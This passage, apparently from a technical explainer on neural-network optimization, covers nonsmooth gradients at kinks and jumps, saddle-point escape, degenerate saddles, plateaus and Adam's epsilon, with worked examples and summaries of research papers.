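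Bolte and Pauwels used this idea to prove a convergence theorem for SGD with ordinary automatic differentiation. They assume that the parameters stay bounded and that the learning rate at step k is cαₖ, where αₖ shrinks faster than 1/log k. For almost every starting point and almost every constant c between 0 and 1, the loss converges and the parameters approach only Clarke critical points, never artificial ones.

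The theorem covers nearly all functions used in deep learning because they are tame, roughly meaning that they consist of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together neatly. Bareilles and colleagues list ReLU, tanh, GELU, squared error and cross-entropy among the tame functions, and adding, multiplying or composing tame functions gives another tame function. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (Traoré, 2026) extends the convergence result to continuous piecewise smooth functions whose pieces need not fit together so neatly. The extension matters mainly for theory, since the earlier results already covered ReLU networks.

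These theorems require the learning rate to shrink toward zero, so they do not rule out the bounce on |x| with a fixed learning rate. They also give no rate of convergence, and a Clarke critical point can be a poor place to stop, as with −ReLU.

### Low precision makes exact kinks common

Because computers round numbers, a tiny input to ReLU can become exactly zero. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues trained two copies of a digit classifier from the same initial weights on the same batches. The copies differed only in the slope of ReLU at zero, which was 0 in one and 1 in the other. In 32-bit arithmetic, their weights were identical until iteration 65, when one neuron's input was exactly zero, and differed from then on. In 64-bit arithmetic, the weights stayed identical for many epochs.

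They also sampled 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers and checked whether the choice of slope changed the gradient on any training image. It did for all the settings at 16-bit precision, 40% at 32-bit and none at 64-bit.

Lee and colleagues give a bound that shows why numerical precision matters. For a single input to a network with a separate bias for every neuron, the share of possible parameter settings that lie on a kink is at most n/M, where n is the total number of kinks across all the activation functions and M is the number of values a parameter can take. With a million ReLU neurons and 32-bit parameters, the bound is about 0.02%. With 16-bit parameters, M is about 65,000, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

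Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, has a kink wherever two values tie for the maximum. Such ties are common in uniform patches. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) compared ways of assigning the gradient to tied values in the image classifier VGG11. The choice changed the gradient by more than ordinary rounding error on every batch at 16-bit precision, on 46.67% of batches at 32-bit precision and on none at 64-bit precision.

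Using a different gradient at a kink can make two runs diverge from each other, but it rarely makes training worse. Boustany found that realistic choices of gradient had no effect on the training loss or test accuracy, and that only extreme ones, far outside the range of valid subgradients, made training unstable. Bertoin and colleagues reported that the slope of ReLU at zero had a significant effect on test accuracy, but a 2023 erratum describes the effect as much weaker.

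### At a jump, the average gradient can be wrong

Jumps are a more serious problem than kinks. Suppose the loss f(x) is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. SGD, Adam and sign descent never move if they start where the slope is zero, even though a small step to the left might reduce the loss to 0.

Adding random noise to the parameter before measuring the loss makes the average loss smooth. If w is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average F(θ) of f(θ + w) has the slope

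F′(θ) = exp(−θ²/(2σ²)) / (√(2π) · σ).

Suppose the loss is 1 when θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the slope of the average loss is 3.99. About 500 of 1,000 samples have a loss of 1, and moving θ to 0.01 raises this number to about 540, so the average loss rises by 0.04. But the gradient of every individual sample is zero, so the average gradient is also zero. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that averaging gradients can give a biased estimate at a jump. More samples do not remove the bias, and the measured variance is zero because all the sample gradients are the same.

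An alternative is to estimate the slope from loss values alone, by averaging

(f(θ + w) − f(θ)) · w/σ²

over many samples. At θ = 0, a sample with w = −0.08 lowers the loss by 1 and contributes 8, while a sample with w = 0.05 changes nothing and contributes 0. The average is 3.99, the correct slope.

First-order estimates differentiate each sample, while zeroth-order estimates use only loss values. The table compares them at θ = 0 with σ = 0.1 on the jump, a straight line with slope 1, and a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = −0.001 and x = 0. Each entry gives the mean of the estimate and, in parentheses, the standard deviation of a single sample.

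| Loss | True slope of the average | First-order | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 (0) | 1 (1.4) |
| Jump | 3.99 | 0 (0) | 3.99 (5.8) |
| Ramp | 3.99 | 3.99 (63) | 3.99 (5.8) |

For the ramp, the first-order estimate is unbiased but misleading in small samples. Only 0.4% of samples land on the ramp, where the gradient is 1,000. A batch of ten misses the ramp 96% of the time, and then both the estimate and its sample variance are zero. When one sample does hit the ramp, the estimate is 100. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. Replacing a simulator's jumps with very steep slopes therefore makes it continuous but does not make small-batch first-order estimates reliable.

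Zeroth-order estimates need more samples when there are more parameters. For a loss that is the sum of d parameters, a single-sample estimate of each slope has variance d + 1. Reaching 10% accuracy takes about 200 samples with one parameter and 100 million with a million parameters. Differentiation gives the exact slopes from one sample.

The smoothed slope also depends on σ. At θ = −0.5 it is only 0.000015 with σ = 0.1, but 0.48 with σ = 0.5. A larger σ makes the jump detectable from farther away, but it also changes the function that the optimizer minimizes.

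### The ball-and-wall experiments

Suh and colleagues tested both estimates in small physics simulations. In one, the optimizer chose the angle for throwing a ball as far as possible past a wall. A small change in the angle could make the ball hit the wall, so the distance had a jump. With first-order estimates, gradient descent got stuck in a flat region, while zeroth-order estimates led it to the best angle. In another simulation, a ball had to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. First-order estimates drove the optimizer into a region where the ball missed the bar, and the optimizer never recovered.

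Many methods combine the two estimates to get the low variance of one and the robustness of the other:

g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀,  α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁),

where g₁ is the first-order estimate, g₀ the zeroth-order estimate, and V₁ and V₀ their measured variances. At a jump this rule can choose the wrong estimate, because V₁ = 0 gives α = 1. Suh and colleagues therefore lowered α whenever the two estimates disagreed by too much, with a tolerance γ for the total error. If the estimates are 0 and 4, the uncertainty of the second is 0.4 and γ is 1, α can be at most (1 − 0.4)/4 = 0.15. If the uncertainty alone exceeds γ, the method uses only loss values. With this rule, the optimizer succeeded in both simulations.

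Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and found the tolerance γ hard to set. Suitable values ranged from 0.005 to at least 10 million across their tasks. In the ball-and-wall task, with σ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, γ = 0.005 correctly reduced α near the largest jump, at an angle of about 0.7. With only ten samples, the same γ set α to zero and discarded useful gradients.

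Their replacement compares how much the losses vary with how much the gradients vary. If the loss is smooth, large differences in loss between samples require sizable gradients. The test trusts the first-order estimate only if

V₁ + e ≥ 2(1 − c)V_f/σ² − 2‖g₁‖²,

where V₁ is here the variance of the individual gradients, V_f the variance of the losses, e an allowance for sampling error and c a tolerance for departures from a quadratic. With c = 0.3 and e = 0, the jump at θ = 0 gives 0 on the left and 35 on the right, so the test fails and the method uses loss values. For the line, the right side is −0.6 and the test passes. Onoda and colleagues used c = 0.3 in every task where they ran the test, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well for optimization. In the ball-and-wall task, the test still detected the jump with ten samples. In optimization runs with 50 samples per step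 and 20 seeds, both the old and the new method avoided the collisions.

Jumps mattered less in more realistic tasks. Onoda and colleagues trained simulated walking and hopping robots, Ant and Hopper, with ground contact 10 and 50 times stiffer than in an earlier study. Suh and colleagues' method did not beat plain variance weighting on either robot at any γ tested. The method that worked best on both robots computed the weights separately for each time step and action component, and did not test for jumps. This suggests that noisy gradients were a bigger obstacle than undetected jumps in these two tasks, although tasks with sharper or more frequent contacts could behave differently.

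## Saddle points

At a saddle point, even the exact gradient is zero. Near the saddle point, the gradient is too small to move the optimizer quickly, although the loss falls in at least one direction.

Along a direction with curvature −λ, the loss is −½λy², where y is the displacement from the saddle. The gradient is −λy, so each step of gradient descent multiplies y by 1 + ηλ, while each step of sign descent moves y by η. The table shows how many steps each method needs to go from y = 10⁻⁶ to |y| = 1 with η = 0.1, both with exact gradients and with Gaussian gradient noise of standard deviation 0.01. The noisy results are for a typical run.

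| Optimizer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no noise | 145 | 13,800 |
| Sign descent, no noise | 10 | 10 |
| SGD, with noise | 64 | 3,800 |
| Sign descent, with noise | 10 | 26 |

Weak curvature delays gradient descent's escape more than starting close to the saddle does. Starting a thousand times closer adds only 72 steps at λ = 1, whereas reducing λ a hundredfold makes the escape take about 95 times as long. Noise helps SGD by immediately pushing y away from zero, but it slows sign descent at λ = 0.01 because it often flips the sign of the gradient near the saddle.

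Momentum helps only indirectly, by allowing a larger learning rate. At λ = 1 and η = 0.1, adding momentum with β = 0.9 increases gradient descent's escape time from 145 steps to about 225, because the averaged gradient lags behind the growing one. But if another direction has curvature 10, plain gradient descent diverges at η = 1, while gradient descent with momentum remains stable and leaves the saddle in 52 steps.

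Sign descent loses its advantage when the escape direction mixes coordinates. The loss

L(x, y) = ¼(x + y)² − ¼λ(x − y)²

has curvature 1 when x and y change together and −λ when they change in opposite directions. Suppose both start at about 0.05 and differ by 10⁻⁶. Both gradients are positive, so sign descent with η = 0.1 moves both parameters to about −0.05, then back to 0.05, and so on forever. The difference between them stays at 10⁻⁶. Gradient descent is slow here too, but the difference grows by a factor of 1 + ηλ per step, exactly as before.

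Adam can also be slower than sign descent. At λ = 0.01 the first gradient is 10⁻⁸, equal to Adam's usual ε, so Adam's first step is half as long. After a steep slope, Adam can be slow for much longer because its second-moment estimate still reflects the earlier, larger gradients.

### Random starts avoid strict saddles

A saddle point is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. They assumed that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, that its curvature never exceeds a limit ℓ in absolute value, and that the step size η is fixed and below 1/ℓ. The starting point must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.

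One of their examples is the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at the origin. Gradient descent reaches the saddle only if it starts with y = 0, and those starting points form a line, which has no area. Near any strict saddle, the points that converge to it form a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have zero volume. When η is below 1/ℓ, every step is reversible, so the starting points that lead to this surface also have zero volume.

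The saddles of a neural network often form continuous curves or surfaces, since many weight settings compute the same function. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to these saddles. The condition on η is harder to satisfy, because at the edge of stability the sharpness is about 2/η, which makes η about twice as large as the theorem allows.

For some problems, an optimizer only has to avoid strict saddles to reach a global minimum. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) describes several in which every local minimum is also global. It also notes that convergence with probability one can be slow.

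### Escape can take exponentially long

Passing one saddle can bring the optimizer closer to the next. Suppose a run has to pass four saddles, each with its own escape direction, whose curvature is 1 before the run reaches that saddle and −1 at it. With η = 0.1 and a start at 0.001 in every direction, the first escape takes 73 steps. During those steps the displacement along the second escape direction shrinks by a tenth per step, to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the second escape takes 154 steps. The third takes 324 and the fourth 682.

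In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a smooth surface on which the time gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of saddles it must pass. If the upward curvature is proportional to L and the downward curvature to γ, each escape takes at least about (L + γ)/γ times as long as the one before. With the constants in their proof this ratio is 3.7, so passing ten saddles takes at least 136,000 steps and passing twenty takes at least 69 billion. The slowdown affects every starting point in a cube around the origin, so a lucky initialization within it does not help. In simulations with five and ten dimensions, the time spent at each saddle grew by a constant factor from one to the next, as predicted.

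This is a worst case, because the minima lie outside the region where the run starts and the saddles are lined up so that each escape delays the next. Du and colleagues point out that on other problems, such as computing the square root of a matrix, gradient descent with a reasonable starting point stays away from the saddles. However, escape can be exponentially slow even without a long chain of saddles. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, constructed a function of only two parameters where this happens.

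### Added noise makes escape efficient

In the four-saddle example, adding a random displacement of about 0.001 at each saddle would keep every escape at roughly 73 steps. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) proposed adding noise to every SGD step, which guarantees some noise in the escape direction, whereas ordinary gradient noise does not. For a network with two one-weight layers and error ½(w₁w₂x − y)² on each example, the gradient at w₁ = w₂ = 0 is zero for every example, so SGD never leaves that saddle if it starts there, whatever batches it draws.

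The 2015 method needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of parameters d. With a million parameters that is 10²⁴. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, reduced the dependence to log⁴(d) with a method called perturbed gradient descent:

1. Take ordinary gradient steps while the gradient is large.
2. When the gradient norm falls below a threshold, add a small random vector to the parameters, unless the last perturbation was too recent.
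3. If the loss has not fallen enough after a fixed number of further steps, stop and return the point from before the perturbation.

Randomly perturbing the parameters helps gradient descent escape a saddle point because the points from which it would get stuck form only a thin band around the saddle, and a random perturbation rarely moves the parameters into that band. Going from a thousand to a billion parameters increases the bound on the number of steps by a factor of at most 81.

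Jin and colleagues assume that the gradient and the Hessian both change at a limited rate. If ρ is the limit for the Hessian, the method finds a point where

‖∇L‖ ≤ ε and the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least −√(ρε).

With ρ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the returned point may still have curvature −0.01 in some direction, the case in which gradient descent needed 13,800 steps. As ε shrinks, the number of steps grows as 1/ε². For SGD with added noise, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound that grows as 1/ε⁴, provided each batch's gradient also changes at a limited rate.

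### Newton's method goes to the saddle

Newton's method divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the curvature in that direction:

θ ← θ − H⁻¹∇L(θ).

Dividing the gradient by the curvature in each direction fixes the slow valley discussed earlier, because flat directions get longer steps. But dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step. On ½(x² − λy²), the gradient is (x, −λy), and dividing by the curvatures 1 and −λ gives (x, y). Subtracting this from the position (x, y) takes the optimizer exactly to the saddle at the origin, from any starting point. Adam doesn't reverse the step, because it divides by √v̂ + ε, which is always positive.

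One remedy is to divide the gradient by the absolute value of the curvature, as the saddle-free Newton method does. The displacement y then doubles at every step and grows from 10⁻⁶ to 1 in 20 steps, whatever λ is.

Cubic regularization, which Nesterov and Polyak analyzed in 2006, instead chooses the step s that minimizes

∇L · s + ½sᵀHs + (M/6)‖s‖³,

where M is an upper limit on how fast the Hessian changes. The first two terms are the usual quadratic approximation, which falls without limit along a direction of negative curvature. The cubic term makes long steps costly, so the minimum lies a finite distance away on the downhill side. At y = 10⁻⁶ with λ = 0.01 and M = 1, the first step has length 0.02, about 2λ/M, although the gradient is only 10⁻⁸. The method reaches y = 1 in 13 steps.

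Jin and colleagues compare how many steps such methods need in the worst case. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Needed at each step | Growth in steps | At ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed gradient descent | Gradient | log⁴(d)/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Accelerated methods with curvature | Gradient and products Hu | log(d)/ε^1.75 | 10⁷ |
| Cubic regularization | Full Hessian | 1/ε^1.5 | 10⁶ |

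Taking fewer steps requires more memory or computation per step. For a language model with 124 million parameters, the full Hessian has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Computing the product of the Hessian with a vector u takes about as much computation as a gradient, so the method in the middle row is more realistic for networks.

### Are saddles the main obstacle?

In 2014 Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, not bad local minima, were the main obstacle in training neural networks. A simple version of the argument treats the sign of each curvature at a point of zero gradient as an independent coin toss. With d parameters, the chance that all the curvatures are positive is 2⁻ᵈ, so nearly every such point is a saddle when d is large. Real curvatures are not independent, but analyses of random surfaces led to a related prediction that points of zero gradient with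 fewer downward directions tend to have lower loss.

The claim that saddle points, rather than poor local minima, are the main bottleneck in training is only partly supported. Researchers have proved that all local minima are global for several matrix and tensor problems and for certain classes of deep networks. There is weaker support for the idea that saddles are the main bottleneck. An optimizer started at a random point almost never converges to a strict saddle, and a small amount of noise in the right direction is enough for a fast escape. The number of saddles is also a poor guide to training time, because an optimizer may never come near most of them. Steep curvature and poor conditioning slow training even without a saddle. The claim is most accurate for runs that start next to a saddle, such as those with very small initial weights.

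### Degenerate saddles in deep networks

For two one-weight layers with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. With a third layer, the loss near the origin is

½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² ≈ ½ − w₁w₂w₃,

and every second derivative is zero there. The loss still falls when all three weights grow together, but the Hessian does not show it. Such a saddle is degenerate.

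The results on strict saddles do not apply here. Perturbed gradient descent may return the origin as a solution, because the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues note that deciding whether a degenerate point is a local minimum can be NP-hard, so an efficient general test is unlikely to exist.

Escape is slow because the layers weaken one another's gradients. In a chain of r small weights of equal size w, each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of the others, w^(r−1). If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the steps are small, the weights take the following time to grow from an initial size s to 0.1. Dividing this time by the learning rate η gives the approximate number of steps.

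| Small layers r | s = 0.01 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 500,000 |

With four small layers, gradient descent at η = 0.1 needs about 5 million steps from s = 0.001. Sign descent needs ten steps, even at η = 0.01. Adam's first step is about a tenth of its normal length because the initial gradient of 10⁻⁹ is smaller than ε.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds for wide networks with smooth activations such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. The first r layers start at scale s and the remaining layers at scale one. The escape time is then proportional to

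- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- log(1/s)/Γ for r = 2,
- 1/(Γs^(r−2)) for r of 3 or more.

The exponent depends only on the small layers. Halving s doubles the escape time in a network with three small layers and multiplies it by eight in a network with five. Adding layers of normal scale changes the escape time only by a constant factor.

The other quantity, Γ, is the length of the average of yx, where x is the input vector and y is the target. It measures the linear correlation between inputs and targets, which is the only part of their relationship that affects training while the network's output is nearly zero. For example, inputs of −1 and 1 with targets of −1 and 1, respectively, give Γ = 1. If the target depends only on x² and the inputs are symmetric around zero, Γ is zero. The theory does not cover this case, where any escape depends on weaker, higher-order effects.

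The proof shows that the small layers grow together, so a single number can describe them. In a network without nonlinearities, the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers stays constant when the training steps are very small. A smooth activation σ breaks this rule by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh at z = 0.1, this expression is only −0.0007, so the layers stay nearly balanced until the network has escaped the saddle.

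To test the theory, Rawal and DeWeese fitted the unknown constant to one measurement for each r from 1 to 6, then closely predicted the escape times at other initial scales. A constant fitted to a single measurement on MNIST digits also predicted escape times for CIFAR-10 photographs. Summarizing the target with Γ gave an average error of 0.8%, whereas summaries that ignored how different parts of the target cancel were off by 38% to 49%. The predictions also held for gradient descent and minibatch SGD with finite steps.

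The theory covers only the first escape, for networks with a single output trained on squared error. It does not cover Adam or ReLU, whose kink at zero rules out the approximation used in the proof. Later delays, including the long flat stretches that redundant units can cause, need a separate explanation.

Changing the training method can also change the loss surface. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, studied predictive coding, a brain-inspired alternative to backpropagation that adjusts the network's activities before its weights. For fully connected networks, predictive coding effectively minimizes a rescaled squared error, which under some conditions is much easier to descend than the original error.

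### Saddle escape in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a new task, usually with a small learning rate so that the model keeps what it has learned. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) argue in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* that Adam often does better than SGD in fine-tuning because it escapes saddles at learning rates that leave SGD stuck.

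Their theory concerns diagonal linear networks, in which each output coefficient x is the product of L separate weights. Suppose the first weight is 0 and the others are 0.1. The gradient of the first weight is 0.1^(L−1) times the slope of the loss in x, and any change in that weight changes x by 0.1^(L−1) times as much. Gradient descent therefore moves x at a rate proportional to 0.1^(2(L−1)). Sign descent doesn't use the size of the gradient, so it moves x at a rate proportional to 0.1^(L−1). With three layers, these factors are 10⁻⁴ for gradient descent and 10⁻² for sign descent. With ten layers, they are 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁹.

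In a regression experiment with three layers, gradient descent took much longer than sign descent to leave the saddle. With ten layers, less data and a million steps at η = 0.0001, gradient descent did not escape, while sign descent came close to the true coefficients.

Jacobs and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model and two image classifiers, giving the classifiers new, randomly initialized output layers. They ran SGD once at Adam's best learning rate and once at SGD's own best rate. The table shows validation accuracy in percent.

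| Model and task | SGD at Adam's rate | SGD, tuned | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.2 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-18, Flowers | 1.2 | 62.1 | 80.5 |
| ViT-Large, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| ViT-Large, Flowers | 1.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 43.9 | 84.8 | 86.0 |

The first column is weak evidence for saddles, because SGD takes much shorter steps than Adam at the same learning rate η when gradients are small. In the image tasks, SGD's best learning rate was 100 to 800 times Adam's. On Flowers, SGD at Adam's learning rate moved ViT-Large's parameters a total distance of 0.04, while Adam moved them 8.35. If SGD moved that little, it would fail on a gentle slope too. This explanation fits ResNet-18 less well, because the recorded distances on CIFAR-10 were about the same for both optimizers.

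Tuning SGD closed most of the gap. Adam's remaining lead was below two percentage points for four of the five combinations of model and dataset, but 18 points for ResNet-18 on Flowers. If saddle points caused that lead, they would have to matter much more for ResNet-18 on Flowers than for the other four.

The Hessian provides more direct evidence. Jacobs and colleagues computed its 50 largest eigenvalues for ResNet-18 after fine-tuning and found that Adam gave fewer negative eigenvalues than SGD, and that these were closer to zero. Adam also gave fewer negative eigenvalues with ViT-Large. But the eigenvalues varied widely between random seeds, probably because of the random output layer, and the main comparison uses the seed with the best accuracy. A negative eigenvalue also does not prove that a saddle is slowing training, because a point on an ordinary slope can have one too. The history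 of the gradient would be more informative, because the gradient along the escape direction grows by a nearly constant factor per step during an escape from a strict saddle but hardly changes on a gentle slope.

The theory also assumes exact gradients. With noisy batches, sign steps can cancel even where the true gradient is not zero, as they did at the median in the four-point example.

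## Plateaus

On a plateau, the gradient stays close to zero over an extended region although the loss is still high. Many plateaus surround a saddle point or a line of saddle points. Others contain no point of zero gradient, but their slope is too gentle to be useful to the optimizer.

### Units that pass on almost no gradient

The output of a saturated unit hardly changes when its input changes. Suppose a tanh unit with a single weight w receives the input 1 and should output −1. The loss is ½(tanh w + 1)², and for large w the gradient is about 8e^(−2w). At w = 5, the loss is almost at its upper limit of 2, but the gradient is only 0.00036. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 needs about 13,800 steps to bring w back to zero from there, and about 300 million from w = 10. Sign descent with the same η needs 50 steps from w = 5 and 100 from w = 10, because it changes w by 0.1 at each step regardless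 of the gradient's size.

Cross-entropy loss prevents saturation in the output layer from causing a plateau when the prediction is wrong, because its gradient with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one. A confident wrong answer therefore produces a gradient with magnitude close to 1. Saturated hidden units can still cause plateaus.

A ReLU unit can be inactive on every training example. If its output is ReLU(x − 5) and all inputs lie between 0 and 3, it always outputs zero, and the gradients of the loss with respect to its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight are zero. Changing the batch doesn't help because the gradients are zero on every example. The unit recovers only if earlier layers change enough to shift its inputs. Leaky ReLU avoids the problem by keeping a small slope for negative inputs.

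Gradients can also shrink as they pass back through the layers, because the chain rule multiplies them by one factor per layer. The slope of a sigmoid is at most ¼, so in a chain of ten sigmoid units with weights of 1, less than a millionth of the gradient reaches the first. Normalization layers can shrink gradients too. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) points out that the gradient passing back through such a layer is inversely proportional to the size of the layer's input. In larger networks and at higher learning rates, the input to the last normalization layer may grow, which shrinks the gradient for all earlier layers.

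### Two units that do the same work

A network can also get stuck because two of its units have become copies of each other. Take a network with one input and two hidden units,

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁x) + v₂φ(w₂x),

where φ is a smooth activation. If w₁ and w₂ both equal u, the output is (v₁ + v₂)φ(ux), which a single unit could produce. Only the sum ν = v₁ + v₂ matters, so v₁ = λν and v₂ = (1 − λ)ν give the same function for every λ. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that if u and ν are the best values for a one-unit network, every point on this line has zero gradient in the two-unit network.

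To improve, the units have to become different. Suppose w₁ and w₂ move apart by a small gap δ while their average, weighted by v₁ and v₂, stays at u. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the squared error summed over the data changes by

½λ(1 − λ)Aδ²,  A = ν Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ″(uxᵢ) xᵢ².

The sign of λ(1 − λ)A determines whether the point is a local minimum or a saddle. In one example, Fukumizu and Amari used the logistic activation and 100 slightly noisy data points from the target 2φ(x) − φ(4x). The best one-unit network had ν = 0.984 and u = 0.475, which gave A = 1.91. All the points in the table have the same loss.

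| λ | v₁ | v₂ | λ(1 − λ)A | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | local minimum |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.17 | local minimum |
| 1.1 | 1.08 | −0.10 | −0.21 | saddle |
| 2 | 1.97 | −0.98 | −3.82 | saddle |

The target has output weights of 2 and −1, so if a run's units merge while v₁ and v₂ are both positive, the run has to move along the line until one of these weights changes sign. The loss does not slope in that direction. At λ = 0.5, gradient descent on the average loss with η = 0.1 instead makes the units more alike, halving the gap between them about every 730 steps.

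Fukumizu and Amari argue that the noise of training on one example at a time eventually moves the parameters along the line and out through its saddle part. This movement is slow because both units receive the same examples. The gradient for each output weight is the error times φ(w₁x) or φ(w₂x), which are nearly equal, so the noise hardly changes the difference between v₁ and v₂. In a simulation with two inputs and three tanh units, started near such a local minimum, the error fell very slowly for about five million updates (50,000 passes through 100 examples) and then dropped steeply.

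If two units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they stay identical under gradient descent, as Maleknia and Sato (2026) note in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*. They also stay identical under Adam, since both have the same gradient history. This is one reason to initialize weights at random.

With several inputs, A is a matrix, and if it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the whole line consists of saddles. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) classifies these points for any number of copies of a unit. Copying a unit at a saddle gives only saddles, while copying one at a nondegenerate local minimum gives either only saddles or a mixture of saddles and minima. Widening a network therefore tends to create a way out of a bad minimum, although it may start far along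 the plateau. These results cover networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and squared error. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends Fukumizu and Amari's construction to deep networks.

### Where Adam's advantage ends

Adam moves quickly across many plateaus because it divides the gradient by its recent size. For a steady gradient g without noise, its step is about

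η · g/(|g| + ε).

The constant ε limits how small a gradient Adam can compensate for. The table gives the step length as a multiple of η.

| Gradient | SGD | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.999 |

When the gradient is 10⁻¹⁰ and ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, Adam takes about a hundredth of its normal step. For smaller gradients, its step shrinks in proportion to the gradient, as SGD's would with a learning rate 100 million times Adam's.

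Such small gradients do occur in large models. In *Small-scale proxies*, the root mean square of the gradient fell to about 10⁻⁸ in the largest transformer at the highest learning rate, and Adam's updates shrank. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and made the gradients collapse less, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains that gradients shrink as layers get wider, so any fixed ε will dominate them in a wide enough model. But too small an ε made training unstable. The same paper proposes replacing Adam's division with an arctangent, which needs no ε.

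Averaging gradients over a batch can also make them small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes training networks to break a language model's internal activity into simpler features. The RMS of the averaged gradients was often tiny, so the researchers used ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less in some of the largest runs. Once ε was small enough, tuning it further brought no significant benefit.

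A smaller ε helps only if ε is the larger part of the denominator. *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) studies matrix sensing, the recovery of a matrix from indirect measurements, and finds that lowering ε below 10⁻⁸ made no difference. The parameters were oscillating along steep directions at the edge of stability, which made the gradients in nearly flat directions oscillate too. This kept √v̂ in the flat directions far above ε, at a level proportional to the learning rate. For example, if a flat parameter has a true gradient of 10⁻⁹ but its measured gradient swings by 10⁻⁵, Adam's average step is a ten-thousandth of η, however small ε is.

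Lowering the learning rate lowers this floor. Cutting the rate tenfold midway through the run reduced the final error by a factor of 53 to 224 compared with keeping the original rate. Compared with using the lower rate from the start, the midway cut was 1.4 times better on one version of the problem and 1.8 times worse on another.

### When noise is larger than the gradient

Batch noise has the same effect on Adam as these oscillations. Suppose the true gradient is 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then √v̂ is about 0.1, so Adam moves downhill by only 0.01η per step on average, while the noise moves it by about η in a random direction. After n steps, the downhill movement is 0.01ηn and the random movement is about η√n, so the downhill movement exceeds the random movement only after 10,000 steps.

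SGD also needs 10,000 steps for this, because its movement from the gradient and its movement from noise both scale with η. In general, the number of steps is the square of the ratio of noise to gradient. A batch 100 times larger cuts the noise by a factor of 10, so SGD needs only 100 steps, but it uses the same total number of examples.

Noise can help an optimizer leave a saddle, but it can also prolong a plateau. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a small transformer with AdamW on strings that each had K possible answers, with a two-character selector showing which was correct. A model that ignores the selector can't get its loss below log K, or about 3.0 for K = 20. In every run, the loss fell to this level within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to thousands of steps and then dropped to nearly zero.

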